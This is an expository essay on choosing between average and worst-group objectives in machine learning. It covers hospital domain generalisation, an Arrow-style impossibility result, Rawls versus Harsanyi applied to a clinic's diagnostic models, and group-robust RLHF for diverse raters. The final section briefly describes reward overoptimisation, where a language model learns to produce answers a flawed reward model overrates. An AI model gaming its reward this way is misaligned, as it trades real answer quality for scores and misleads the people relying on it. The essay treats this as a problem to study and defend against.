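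The designer sees losses only for the training domains, so the method replaces each loss with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. The estimated distribution then extends beyond the highest observed loss. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this pushes the model towards equal losses in every domain. With the coloured digits, the model learned to ignore colour and reached 71.4% accuracy on the test domain. Ignoring colour lowered accuracy somewhat in both training domains, so it is sensible only if colour might stop predicting the label.

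The researchers also trained models on pictures from 243 wildlife cameras and tested them on 48 others. The table shows the loss, so lower is better:

| | Mean | Median camera | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

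Group DRO was worse than ERM even on the worst camera. The quantile method's lower mean is odd, since ERM targets an average, and Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be unrepresentative. On a dataset of molecules with 43,793 test domains, the quantile method at $\alpha = 0.99$ came closer to the expected trade-off, raising the mean loss slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053, and reducing the worst from 16.04 to 7.16.

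A quantile doesn't depend on how large the errors are in the domains beyond it. If ten of 100 hospitals have an error rate of 20% and the rest do better, the error rates at those ten could rise to 90% without changing the objective at $\alpha = 0.9$. CVaR over hospitals would increase, because it averages the worst losses. Also, 90% of hospitals may treat a share of patients that is far from 90%. With only three training hospitals, the estimated 90th percentile depends largely on the width of the bell curves.

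More records from the same hospitals can't show which hospitals will use the model next. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, therefore call the choice between average and worst case subjective and normative, and would leave it to the model's operator.

### When a hospital gains and some of its patients lose

A hospital with too few records can add records from other hospitals to its training data. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 more. They then added 1,000 patients from either another hospital or the same one and trained again.

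At hospital 167, whichever source the researchers added, the model got better at ranking patients by risk (measured by AUC) overall but worse at ranking Black patients. A method that treats hospitals as groups would count each of these changes as an improvement. Black patients make up 7% of this hospital's patients, so their error rate could rise by 10 percentage points while everyone else's fell by 1, and the hospital's overall error rate would still fall by 0.23 points.

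The repeated declines at this hospital are weaker evidence than "every time" suggests, because they all involve the same starting model and the same small group of patients. The hospital had 154 Black patients in all, so a test sample of 400 would contain about 29. But similar conflicts appeared elsewhere. At hospital 458, every added source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, while accuracy for patients recorded as "Other" nearly always fell. At hospital 420, accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell even when the extra records came from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals can't be the whole explanation.

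On average across hospitals, adding the best source raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, and adding the worst lowered it by 4.1. With the study's main model, a logistic regression, none of the obvious ways to choose a source was reliable. Choosing sources with the most patients from the group, the highest share of them, or the most similar ones had no significant link with the group's results.

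A better guide was the gap between how often the model predicts an outcome for a group and how often it occurs. If 10% of a group have the outcome and the model predicts it for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for that group must be wrong, so part of the link between the gap and accuracy is arithmetic. Adding records from a hospital where the outcome is more common can widen the gap. Measuring it requires outcome data for the group at the hospital that will use the model.

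Treating every combination of hospital and ethnicity as a separate group would often produce tiny groups (one of the 12 hospitals had three Asian patients). As with the chest X-ray models, it is more practical to train on whatever mix works best and check the results for each ethnic group with enough patients.

### Can any rule combine the hospitals fairly?

All the targets above compare losses across domains. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves what happens if such comparisons aren't allowed, by adapting Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about voting. Hospitals take the place of voters, and models take the place of candidates. A rule looks at each model's loss in each hospital and chooses among the models on offer. It has to work for any pattern of losses and meet five conditions:

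1. **Consistency.** If the rule picks model $f$ over $g$, offering a third model as well doesn't make it pick $g$.
2. **Pareto optimality.** If $f$ has a lower loss than $g$ in every hospital, the rule picks $f$.
3. **Independence.** The choice between two models depends only on the losses of those two.
4. **No comparison of losses across hospitals.** Multiplying one hospital's losses by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the choice.
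5. **No dictator.** No single hospital settles every choice. Muandet calls this "collective intelligence".

With three or more hospitals, no rule meets all five. (Muandet's formal version of the third condition is stronger and already limits the rule to rankings, which would make the fourth redundant. The proof needs only the version given here.)

The proof first shows that the rule can use only each hospital's ranking of the models. Suppose a hospital has an error rate of 10% with $f$ and 12% with $g$. By condition 4, we can rescale these to 10% and 90% without changing the choice. By condition 3, the rule can't use other models' error rates to recover the original scale, so it can use only the fact that $f$ has the lower error rate at that hospital.

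A set of hospitals is decisive if the rule picks $f$ over $g$ whenever all of them prefer $f$, whatever the others prefer. By condition 2, the set of all hospitals is decisive. Muandet shows that a set decisive for one pair of models is decisive for every pair. Suppose we split a decisive set into two parts. Both parts prefer $f$ to $g$, the first also prefers $f$ to $h$, and the second also prefers $h$ to $g$. The rule must rank $f$ above $g$. If it also ranks $f$ above $h$, it agrees with the first part on a pair where nobody else's preference was fixed, so the first part is decisive by itself. If it doesn't, $h$ is at least as good as $f$ and therefore ranks above $g$, so the second part is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive hospital, which condition 5 forbids.

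The only rule that meets the first four conditions is to minimise one hospital's loss and ignore the others. Muandet calls this ERM and suggests that experiments on benchmarks such as DomainBed had already shown the result. But ERM in those benchmarks uses all the training domains, which is a different rule and violates condition 4. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why ERM did so well there.

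Anyone who wants to learn from several hospitals has to give something up. Without consistency, the choice between two models could depend on which others were available, which would make model selection very hard. Few people would drop Pareto optimality. Many domain generalisation methods instead restrict the patterns of losses that can occur by assuming that all domains share some structure, but this assumption is usually hard to check. Han and colleagues' relative improvement meets condition 4 but gives up independence, because its ranking of two models also depends on a baseline and on each group's best model.

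The pooled average, the average over hospitals and the worst hospital all violate condition 4. If we multiplied the largest hospital's losses by ten in the earlier example, the last two targets would switch to model A. Whether it is reasonable to compare losses across hospitals depends on what they measure. Muandet asks whether the same gain from a diagnostic system means as much at a hospital in Baltimore as at one in Thailand. If the loss counts missed cases of the same disease, the comparison seems fair, unless one hospital has a second test that would catch most of the missed cases. Once losses are comparable, the theorem no longer rules out any of the three targets, but it doesn't help us choose between them.

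## Do moral theories support protecting the worst-off group?

Researchers who want a moral argument for minimising the worst case instead of an average usually turn to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Suppose a clinic has 900 younger and 100 older patients and can choose among three diagnostic models:

| Model | Error rate (younger / older) | Errors (younger / older) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
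| A | 5% / 40% | 45 / 40 | 85 |
| B | 15% / 30% | 135 / 30 | 165 |
| C | 28% / 28% | 252 / 28 | 280 |

Moving from A to B prevents 10 errors among older patients and adds 90 among younger ones. Moving from B to C prevents 2 more and adds another 117. ERM would select A and group DRO would select C.

### One veil, two rules

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or luck. This "veil of ignorance" stops people in the "original position" from favouring themselves. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would allow social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The second condition, the difference principle, gives way to liberty and opportunity when they conflict.

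The usual argument for the difference principle relies on maximin, but Rawls didn't recommend maximin for decisions in general. It suits the original position because people there can't estimate probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face some outcomes they could not accept.

John Harsanyi had used a similar veil before Rawls, with one difference: people assume that they have an equal chance of being anyone. If person $i$ has utility $u_i$, the expected utility of someone behind this veil is

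$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

which is the average utility of the $n$ people in the society. A rational chooser would therefore maximise the average. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a road.

A person with an equal chance of being any of the clinic's patients would face an 8.5% risk of error with A, 16.5% with B and 28% with C. They would choose A if every error did the same harm. But Harsanyi's rule averages utilities, so the choice depends on how much harm each error does. B would be better than A if an error harmed an older patient more than nine times as much as a younger one, and C would be best if it did more than 58.5 times as much harm.

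Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, presents both rules as versions of one game. One player designs a society, and an opponent then decides which inhabitant the designer will be. If the opponent may choose any probability distribution over the inhabitants, the designer has to maximise the lowest utility. If the opponent has to use one fixed distribution, the designer maximises average utility. Rawls's rule therefore corresponds to the largest possible uncertainty set and Harsanyi's to the smallest.

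The game doesn't show which set is morally right. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree because they hold different moral ideals, not because of a mistake in decision theory. Rawls leaves out probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi includes them to represent an impersonal point of view. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, respond to Johan Gustafsson's argument that people behind the veil would reject the difference principle. They reply that his models extend individual rationality to collective choices in a way that already assumes utilitarianism. If they and Moehler are right, a designer can't settle the question by imagining the veil, because the answer depends on the moral assumptions the designer builds into it.

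Rawls also has an argument that doesn't rely on attitudes to risk. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls thinks fair cooperation should benefit everyone compared with an equal division. At the clinic, C is the equal division. Moving from C to B would lower younger patients' error rate by 13 points and raise older patients' by 2, so older patients could object that others gain at their expense. This is probably the best Rawlsian case for C, but it requires treating C as a fair starting point and the patients as partners in a shared project, perhaps because they all contribute records.

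### How Rawlsian is worst-group training?

Machine learning papers often treat worst-group training as directly connected to Rawls's theory of justice. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) equates a form of minimax training with the difference principle, and *GF-Score* (2026) cites Rawlsian maximin as a philosophical foundation for putting the worst-off group first. Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, present Rawls's theory as a route to solving algorithmic bias. Worst-group training and the difference principle share a form, since both judge an arrangement by its worst position, but Rawls's principle rests on premises that may not hold for a diagnostic model.

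Rawls applied the principle to the basic structure of society, which the Prindle Institute (2026) lists as the constitution, the judiciary, property, the economy and the family. One clinic's model is not such an institution, but the boundary is open to dispute. Samuel Freeman, writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, is among several scholars who extend Rawls's principles to private law. In *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, Westerstrand (2025) uses the idea of a basic structure to analyse digital systems that affect much of people's lives. A national system that allocates medical care might qualify, but a classifier for wildlife photographs would not.

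The principle also concerns people's prospects over a whole life, including their income, wealth and opportunities. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) acknowledges that developers often lack information about long-term welfare and have no measure of it that works for every use. It suggests looking at the goods directly at stake, such as loans or health. But error rates can be a poor measure of even these goods. If most errors for older patients were false alarms and most errors for younger ones were missed cancers, younger patients could be worse off under model A despite their 5% error rate.

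Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their social position, before considering any particular model, whereas group DRO identifies them by their loss. If the clinic's richest patients had a rare disease that was hard to diagnose, group DRO would prioritize them over poorer patients whose error rate was lower. Screening tests raise another problem, since a patient who gets a false all-clear may be worse off than with no test. If the least advantaged were defined by their outcomes and included such patients, Rawls's principle would rule out screening, however many lives it saved.

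In one respect, group DRO is closer to Rawls than individual maximin is. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a group broader than the very worst off. Group DRO also averages within the group it protects.

The conditions that favour maximin behind the veil are mostly absent at the clinic. It knows how many patients belong to each group, younger patients have a lot to gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the clinic can replace the model next year. The stakes may still be very high, and *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) cites work that recommends maximin for high-stakes decisions where risk aversion is appropriate. But if any error could be fatal, someone who might be any of the 1,000 patients would have good reason to avoid C, which makes 280 errors.

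### Applying the principle one system at a time

Suppose a developer accepts the difference principle for society as a whole and builds it into each model. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, challenges the assumption that satisfying the principle in each system satisfies it overall. A clinic where every patient takes two tests shows how the assumption can fail:

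| Errors per 100 patients (younger / older) | Heart test | Skin test | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal models | 5 / 20 | 20 / 5 | 25 / 25 |
| Equal models | 19 / 19 | 19 / 19 | 38 / 38 |

Maximin selects the equal model for each test, because 19 is lower than 20. Together, those two choices give both groups 13 more errors per 100 patients than the unequal models would have. If $C_{jk}$ is the loss of group $k$ in system $j$, the general relation is

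$$\max_k \sum_j C_{jk} \;\le\; \sum_j \max_k C_{jk}$$

Choosing each model by maximin minimises the right-hand side, while applying the difference principle to the systems together would minimise the left. The two sides are equal when the same group has the highest loss in every system, so the objection is weaker if, for example, older patients do worst whichever models the clinic chooses. Data on many systems could show how often this happens, but a clinic rarely has data on the other systems that affect its patients.

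*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, agrees that local use of the principle can't ensure fairness across society. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income might do more. Such policies act directly on life prospects, which suits Rawls's theory better than adjusting error rates. But they don't help the clinic choose a model, and a basic income doesn't adequately compensate a patient whose cancer was missed.

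Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *Rawlsian AI fairness loopholes*, object that the principle tolerates too much inequality. Developers often build a product first for people who will adopt it quickly, and promise that everyone will benefit later. One company trained a Danish speech recogniser on people aged 20 to 30 from the largest cities, and it worked very poorly for anyone who wasn't young and urban. Developers also often test a product on a representative sample of its current users, which leaves out people who have already given up on it.

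Jørgensen and Søgaard prefer roughly equal performance for all groups. They argue that large gaps drive people away, may reveal that a model relies on spurious correlations, and disappoint users whose expectations come from early adopters the model serves better.

These are good criticisms of how developers use Rawls's principle, but weaker criticisms of the principle itself. It permits an inequality only if the least advantaged benefit from it, and Jørgensen and Søgaard themselves find little evidence that they do. A Rawlsian can also count the absolute loss if a gap eventually drives badly served users away. A rule of strict equality would also have to answer the levelling-down objection.

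### Between the average and the worst group

Many people find A too harsh on older patients and C too costly for younger ones. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, without giving those people absolute priority. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, develops a version for losses and calls the total harm "malfare":

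$$M_p(\theta) = \Big(\sum_k w_k\, C_k(\theta)^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1$$

The weights $w_k$ sum to one. At $p = 1$ this power mean is the ordinary average. At $p = 2$ it is the quadratic mean, which squares the losses before averaging them. As $p$ grows, it approaches the largest group loss.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weights 90/10 | 8.5% | 16.5% | 28% | A |
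| Quadratic mean, weights 90/10 | 13.5% | 17.1% | 28% | A |
| Average, equal weights | 22.5% | 22.5% | 28% | A or B |
| Quadratic mean, equal weights | 28.5% | 23.7% | 28% | B |
| Largest group loss | 40% | 30% | 28% | C |

Cousins derives the formula from conditions on how to combine losses. For example, a higher loss for any group must increase malfare, groups whose losses don't change must not affect a comparison, and doubling every loss must double malfare. A fairness condition requires that bringing losses closer to their average, without changing the average, never increase malfare. Only power means with $p \ge 1$ meet all the conditions.

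The largest group loss is only a limiting case, because it can stay the same when a better-served group's loss rises. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) describes Amartya Sen's fix, leximin, which compares the next-worst positions when the worst are tied.

The conditions don't determine $p$. With weights of 90/10, A is best up to about $p = 2.8$, B from there up to about 33, and C only above that. With equal weights, B is best from just above 1 to about 10. Someone who wants C therefore has to give the worse-off group very strong priority.

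The group weights matter just as much. If the clinic still weights all groups equally but splits younger patients into four groups, each with the same error rate as before, the quadratic mean falls to 18.4% for A and 19.0% for B. A then becomes the better choice, although no patient's risk has changed. Weighting groups by population share avoids this problem, and Cousins gives that as a reason to allow unequal weights.

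Whether the designer counts errors or correct answers can also change the result. Suppose one model has error rates of 1% and 10% on two equally weighted groups, and another has 6% on both. The second model is better by the quadratic mean of the errors (6.0% against 7.1%). The first is better by the geometric mean of the accuracies (94.4% against 94.0%), though this is another standard rule that gives extra weight to the worse-off. Cousins argues for working with losses because there is no neutral way to convert them into utilities.

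For losses between 0 and 1, Cousins proves the same error bound for every $p \ge 1$, so a shortage of data isn't a reason to prefer one value of $p$ to another. With two groups and 1,000 records from each, the estimated malfare of a given model is within 4.7 points of the true value with 95% probability. With 50 records from each, the margin is 21 points.

A designer can also express a compromise by restricting the uncertainty set. Let $w^*$ be the true population shares, and admit every blend that gives each group at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its true share. In the 2023 paper, Cousins shows that the worst-case loss over this set is

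$$\gamma \sum_k w^*_k C_k(\theta) + (1-\gamma) \max_k C_k(\theta)$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$, the clinic's uncertainty set would include every blend with between 5% and 55% older patients. The worst-case losses are 24.25% for A, 23.25% for B and 28% for C, so B is best, as it is for any $\gamma$ between about 0.15 and 0.56. The 55% limit here represents how far the clinic is willing to depart from counting every error equally, not a forecast of the patient mix.

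Sufficientarianism replaces degrees of priority with a minimum standard. Baumann and colleagues apply it to groups by requiring each group's expected utility to reach a threshold. For error rates, the clinic could solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_k w^*_k C_k(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(\theta) \le \tau \ \text{for every group } k$$

where $\tau$ is the highest acceptable error rate. A limit of 40% selects A, 30% selects B and 28% selects C.

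A threshold makes most sense when people benefit only once they reach a certain level. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive, with forty units available. Maximin applied to units of food would give everyone four units, and all ten would die. Giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. A diagnostic model may have a similar threshold if doctors stop using it above a certain error rate.

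The clinic cannot use the standard to choose between models when none of them meets it. At a limit of 25%, A and B both meet the standard for the 900 younger patients, but neither meets it for the older patients. If the clinic maximised the number of patients in groups that met the standard and broke the tie by average error, it would choose A and leave older patients with a 40% error rate.

### Do groups or individuals have the claims?

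Most theories of distributive justice concern individuals. Hertweck and colleagues note that Rawls is an exception, because his difference principle compares social classes through a representative member of each. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes worst-group rules that average within each group as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them.

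Group averages can hide people who are worse off than the group that training protects. For example, all 45 of model A's errors among younger patients could fall on the same 90 people, whose error rate would then be 50%, higher than older patients' 40%.

Comparing individuals directly doesn't distinguish the clinic's three models, because each diagnosis is either right or wrong and the worst-off individual under every model is someone with a wrong one. Hertweck and colleagues suggest applying maximin to the average utility of the worst-off 5% of people, which resembles CVaR. This doesn't distinguish the models either, since each misdiagnoses more than 5% of patients.

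The clinic could compare patients' risks instead, but a patient's risk depends on which facts the clinic considers. The same person might have a 40% risk when classed as an older patient and a 10% risk when classed as an older patient with a complete medical history. So even if claims belong to individuals, the clinic still has to choose groups.

Hertweck and colleagues give groups a different role. They first ask how well a system achieves the chosen ideal for individuals, then whether its failures fall disproportionately on some groups. In one of their examples, six workers earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. Maximin and leximin rank a case where two groups alternate along the scale equally with one where a marginalised group has the three lowest wages. Hertweck and colleagues prefer the alternating case because they assume the groups have similar talents and motivation. On this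 view, a group's high error rate is a sign of possible injustice, even if the moral claims belong to its members rather than to the group.

If individuals have the claims, the number of people affected and the amount each one gains or loses also matter. Maximin ignores both. Suppose the clinic had a million younger patients and 100 older ones. Switching from B to C would add 130,000 errors to prevent 2, and maximin would still require it. Minimising total errors has the opposite fault of allowing large losses for a few people in exchange for tiny gains for many. Lowering the younger patients' error rate by 0.01 points would prevent 100 errors, enough to justify raising the older patients' rate from 40% to 100%, which adds 60.

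Comparing the stakes person by person avoids both results. In the switch from B to C, each younger patient's risk rises by 13 points and each older patient's falls by 2. In the opposite case, each older patient's risk rises by 60 points to lower each younger patient's by 0.01. Hinsch proposes a related test for selection procedures, which requires the burdens on individuals to be proportionate and to fit a just distribution across society.

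Person-by-person comparison is less decisive between A and B. Choosing B over A lowers each older patient's risk by 10 points and raises each younger patient's by 10, so the individual stakes are equal. Older patients start from a worse position, which favours B, but there are nine times as many younger patients, which favours A. How to weigh these two considerations is a moral question that more patient records would not answer.

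## Whose errors count when a language model learns from human preferences?

Each of the clinic's diagnoses was either right or wrong, but people comparing a chatbot's answers can disagree without anyone being mistaken. The model's "error" on a person therefore means failing to give the answer that person prefers. Developers usually train one model on everybody's comparisons, so in most disagreements, the mix of people who made the comparisons determines which answer the model learns to give.

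### How pooled choices become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, called the reference model. People see two of its answers to a prompt and choose one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ so that differences in score predict the choices:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

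This is the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 2.2 predicts that 90% of people choose the first answer. Finally, developers train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each answer, the KL divergence measures the distance from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on that distance.

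*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting a single reward for everybody to their pooled choices reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, with each group weighted by its share of the feedback. Suppose 80% of raters prefer short answers, 20% prefer detailed ones, and everyone chooses their preferred kind 90% of the time. The short answer then wins $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of comparisons, and its reward is $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$ higher than the detailed answer's.

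The last step can turn this majority into near-unanimity in the trained model's answers. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the trained model's odds of giving the short one are $(0.74/0.26)^{1/\lambda}$. It gives the detailed answer 26% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, but only about once in 35,000 answers at $\lambda = 0.1$.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well a single reward model predicts each group's choices as the mix of raters changes. They used GPT-4 to simulate the raters, with instructions describing what each group likes.

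| Ratio of raters | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10:1 in the training data, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. The reported total accuracy also falls, but only because it weights the two groups equally. Weighted 10:1, like the training data, it would be 68.9%, so there is no failure by the standard of pooled training.

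### Training for the least satisfied group

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward with one reward $r_u$ for each group $u$, and trains the language model for whichever group currently expects the lowest reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The method doesn't need group labels, but somebody has to choose the number of groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model on its raters, and repeats. In the experiments, which had two groups with planted preferences, every rater was in the right group after four rounds.

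Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, a small model by current standards, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained version. On one dataset, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. Ordinary RLHF with a 10:1 mix won 55.1% and 45.1%. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have had evenly split data, so ordinary RLHF with a 1:1 mix is a fairer baseline, and it won 56.0% and 52.0%. On the other two datasets, the minority's gain over that baseline was only two or three points. With 50 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so these results are encouraging but not conclusive.

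The max-min objective also depends on the zero point of each group's reward, which choices can't determine. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding 1 to all of the majority's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but it changes who counts as worst off. In the example with short and detailed answers, if each group's two rewards average zero, the max-min solution (ignoring the KL penalty) gives each answer half the time. Adding 1 to the majority's rewards reduces the short answer's share to 27%. Setting the zero point of each group's reward therefore means choosing a baseline constant, even if unintentionally.

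Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by working with prediction loss. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their objective is group DRO applied to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{D_g}\big[-\log \sigma(\lambda h_\pi)\big]$$

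$D_g$ contains group $g$'s comparisons, and $h_\pi$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The algorithm updates the group weights in much the same way as Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm.

A group's prediction loss depends partly on how much its members disagree with each other. If they split 90 to 10 on a pair of answers, the lowest achievable loss is 0.33, and if they split 60 to 40, it is 0.67. Training may therefore concentrate on the group whose members disagree most, even if the model already predicts their preferences as well as possible.

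The two methods also differ in whether the finished model is told which group a user belongs to. Ramesh and colleagues take the groups as given and add each user's group to the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. MaxMin-RLHF is meant to find one way of answering that all groups can accept. The groups therefore compete much less in Ramesh and colleagues' method, mostly for the model's limited capacity. On global opinion data, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-served groups and smaller differences between groups. They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they describe a compromise with ordinary training.

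Both are still linked to reweighting. According to *MPO* (2025), an objective that combines several rewards with fixed weights becomes the max-min objective when the least favourable weights replace the fixed ones.

### When few of the minority are in the sample

A group can get all the weight in training and still do badly if the estimate of its preferences is poor. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward only from that group's choices, so the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$. If a 1% minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its error is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000.

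Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, try to reduce this error by using what the groups have in common. One layer of their reward model learns a few traits, such as correctness or brevity, from everyone's comparisons. Each group has its own output, which combines these traits using weights learned from that group's choices. Training still maximises the lowest group reward.

They tested the design on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones and the minority wanted short, positive ones. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score. The last row is for a max-min model that used the true rewards.

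| Minority's share | Reviews (MaxMin / SharedRep) | Mathematics (MaxMin / SharedRep) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 0.239 / 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 / 0.690 | 0.137 / 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 0.194 / 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | 0.317 / 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 0.296 / 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped in every test where the minority was 10% or less. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better than sharing when the minority was 15% or more, which makes sense if a shared layer blurs real differences once a group has enough data of its own. But the mathematics scores don't change steadily with the minority's share (MaxMin-RLHF scored higher at 1% than at 5%), so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

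Mukherjee and colleagues built a common trait into both tasks. If a real minority disagreed with the majority about a trait the model treats as shared, the majority's data could worsen the estimate of what the minority wants. Collecting more of the minority's choices doesn't carry this risk.

### How far does pooled training fall short of the best average?

Even someone who cares only about average satisfaction has a reason to worry about pooled choices, because a choice doesn't show how much the chooser cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion:

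$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the trained model}}$$

A method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio over all possible populations. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y_1) - u(y_2)))$. A higher $\beta$ means that choices follow utilities more reliably.

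Suppose $\beta = 5$, and answer A has a utility of 1 for 20% of users and 0 for the rest. Every other answer has a utility of 0 for that 20% and 0.1 for everyone else. The 20% choose A 99% of the time, and the other 80% choose it 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another. Yet A has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each other answer. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell that A is the best answer, however many users take part.

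Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It uses no reward model, and instead looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in $\beta$. In their example, most comparisons involve an answer that the reference model almost never gives. A single reward can't fit all the choices at once, so it fits the common comparisons well and misjudges the two answers that the trained model actually has to choose between.

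In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed that this failure comes from the mismatch, not from RLHF itself. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) For RLHF with a cap on rewards, they find that in a representative case distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ limits how far the frequencies of answers in the comparisons can differ from their frequencies under the reference model. If the comparisons use the reference model's own answers, RLHF is as good as any method up to a constant factor.

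This is a substantial defence of RLHF, and its practical advice is to collect comparisons of answers the model really gives. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the model in the matched case as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, but the theorem shows only that RLHF is close to the best that comparisons allow. At $\beta = 5$, even the best such method can give users only 40% of the achievable average.

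Low distortion doesn't protect a minority either. In the example with short and detailed answers, if both groups care equally, a model that always gives the short answer has the highest possible average utility, so its distortion is 1 even though the 20% who wanted detail never get it.

### Disagreement and a faulty reward are different problems

Robust RLHF methods often guard against a different danger, that the reward model is wrong about everybody. As training continues, the learned reward can keep rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls, because the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

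*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) puts an uncertainty set around the learned reward. In the version used for training, the rewards of all the possible answers to a prompt may differ from the learned rewards by at most $\delta$ in total. The method then minimises the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same possible rewards.

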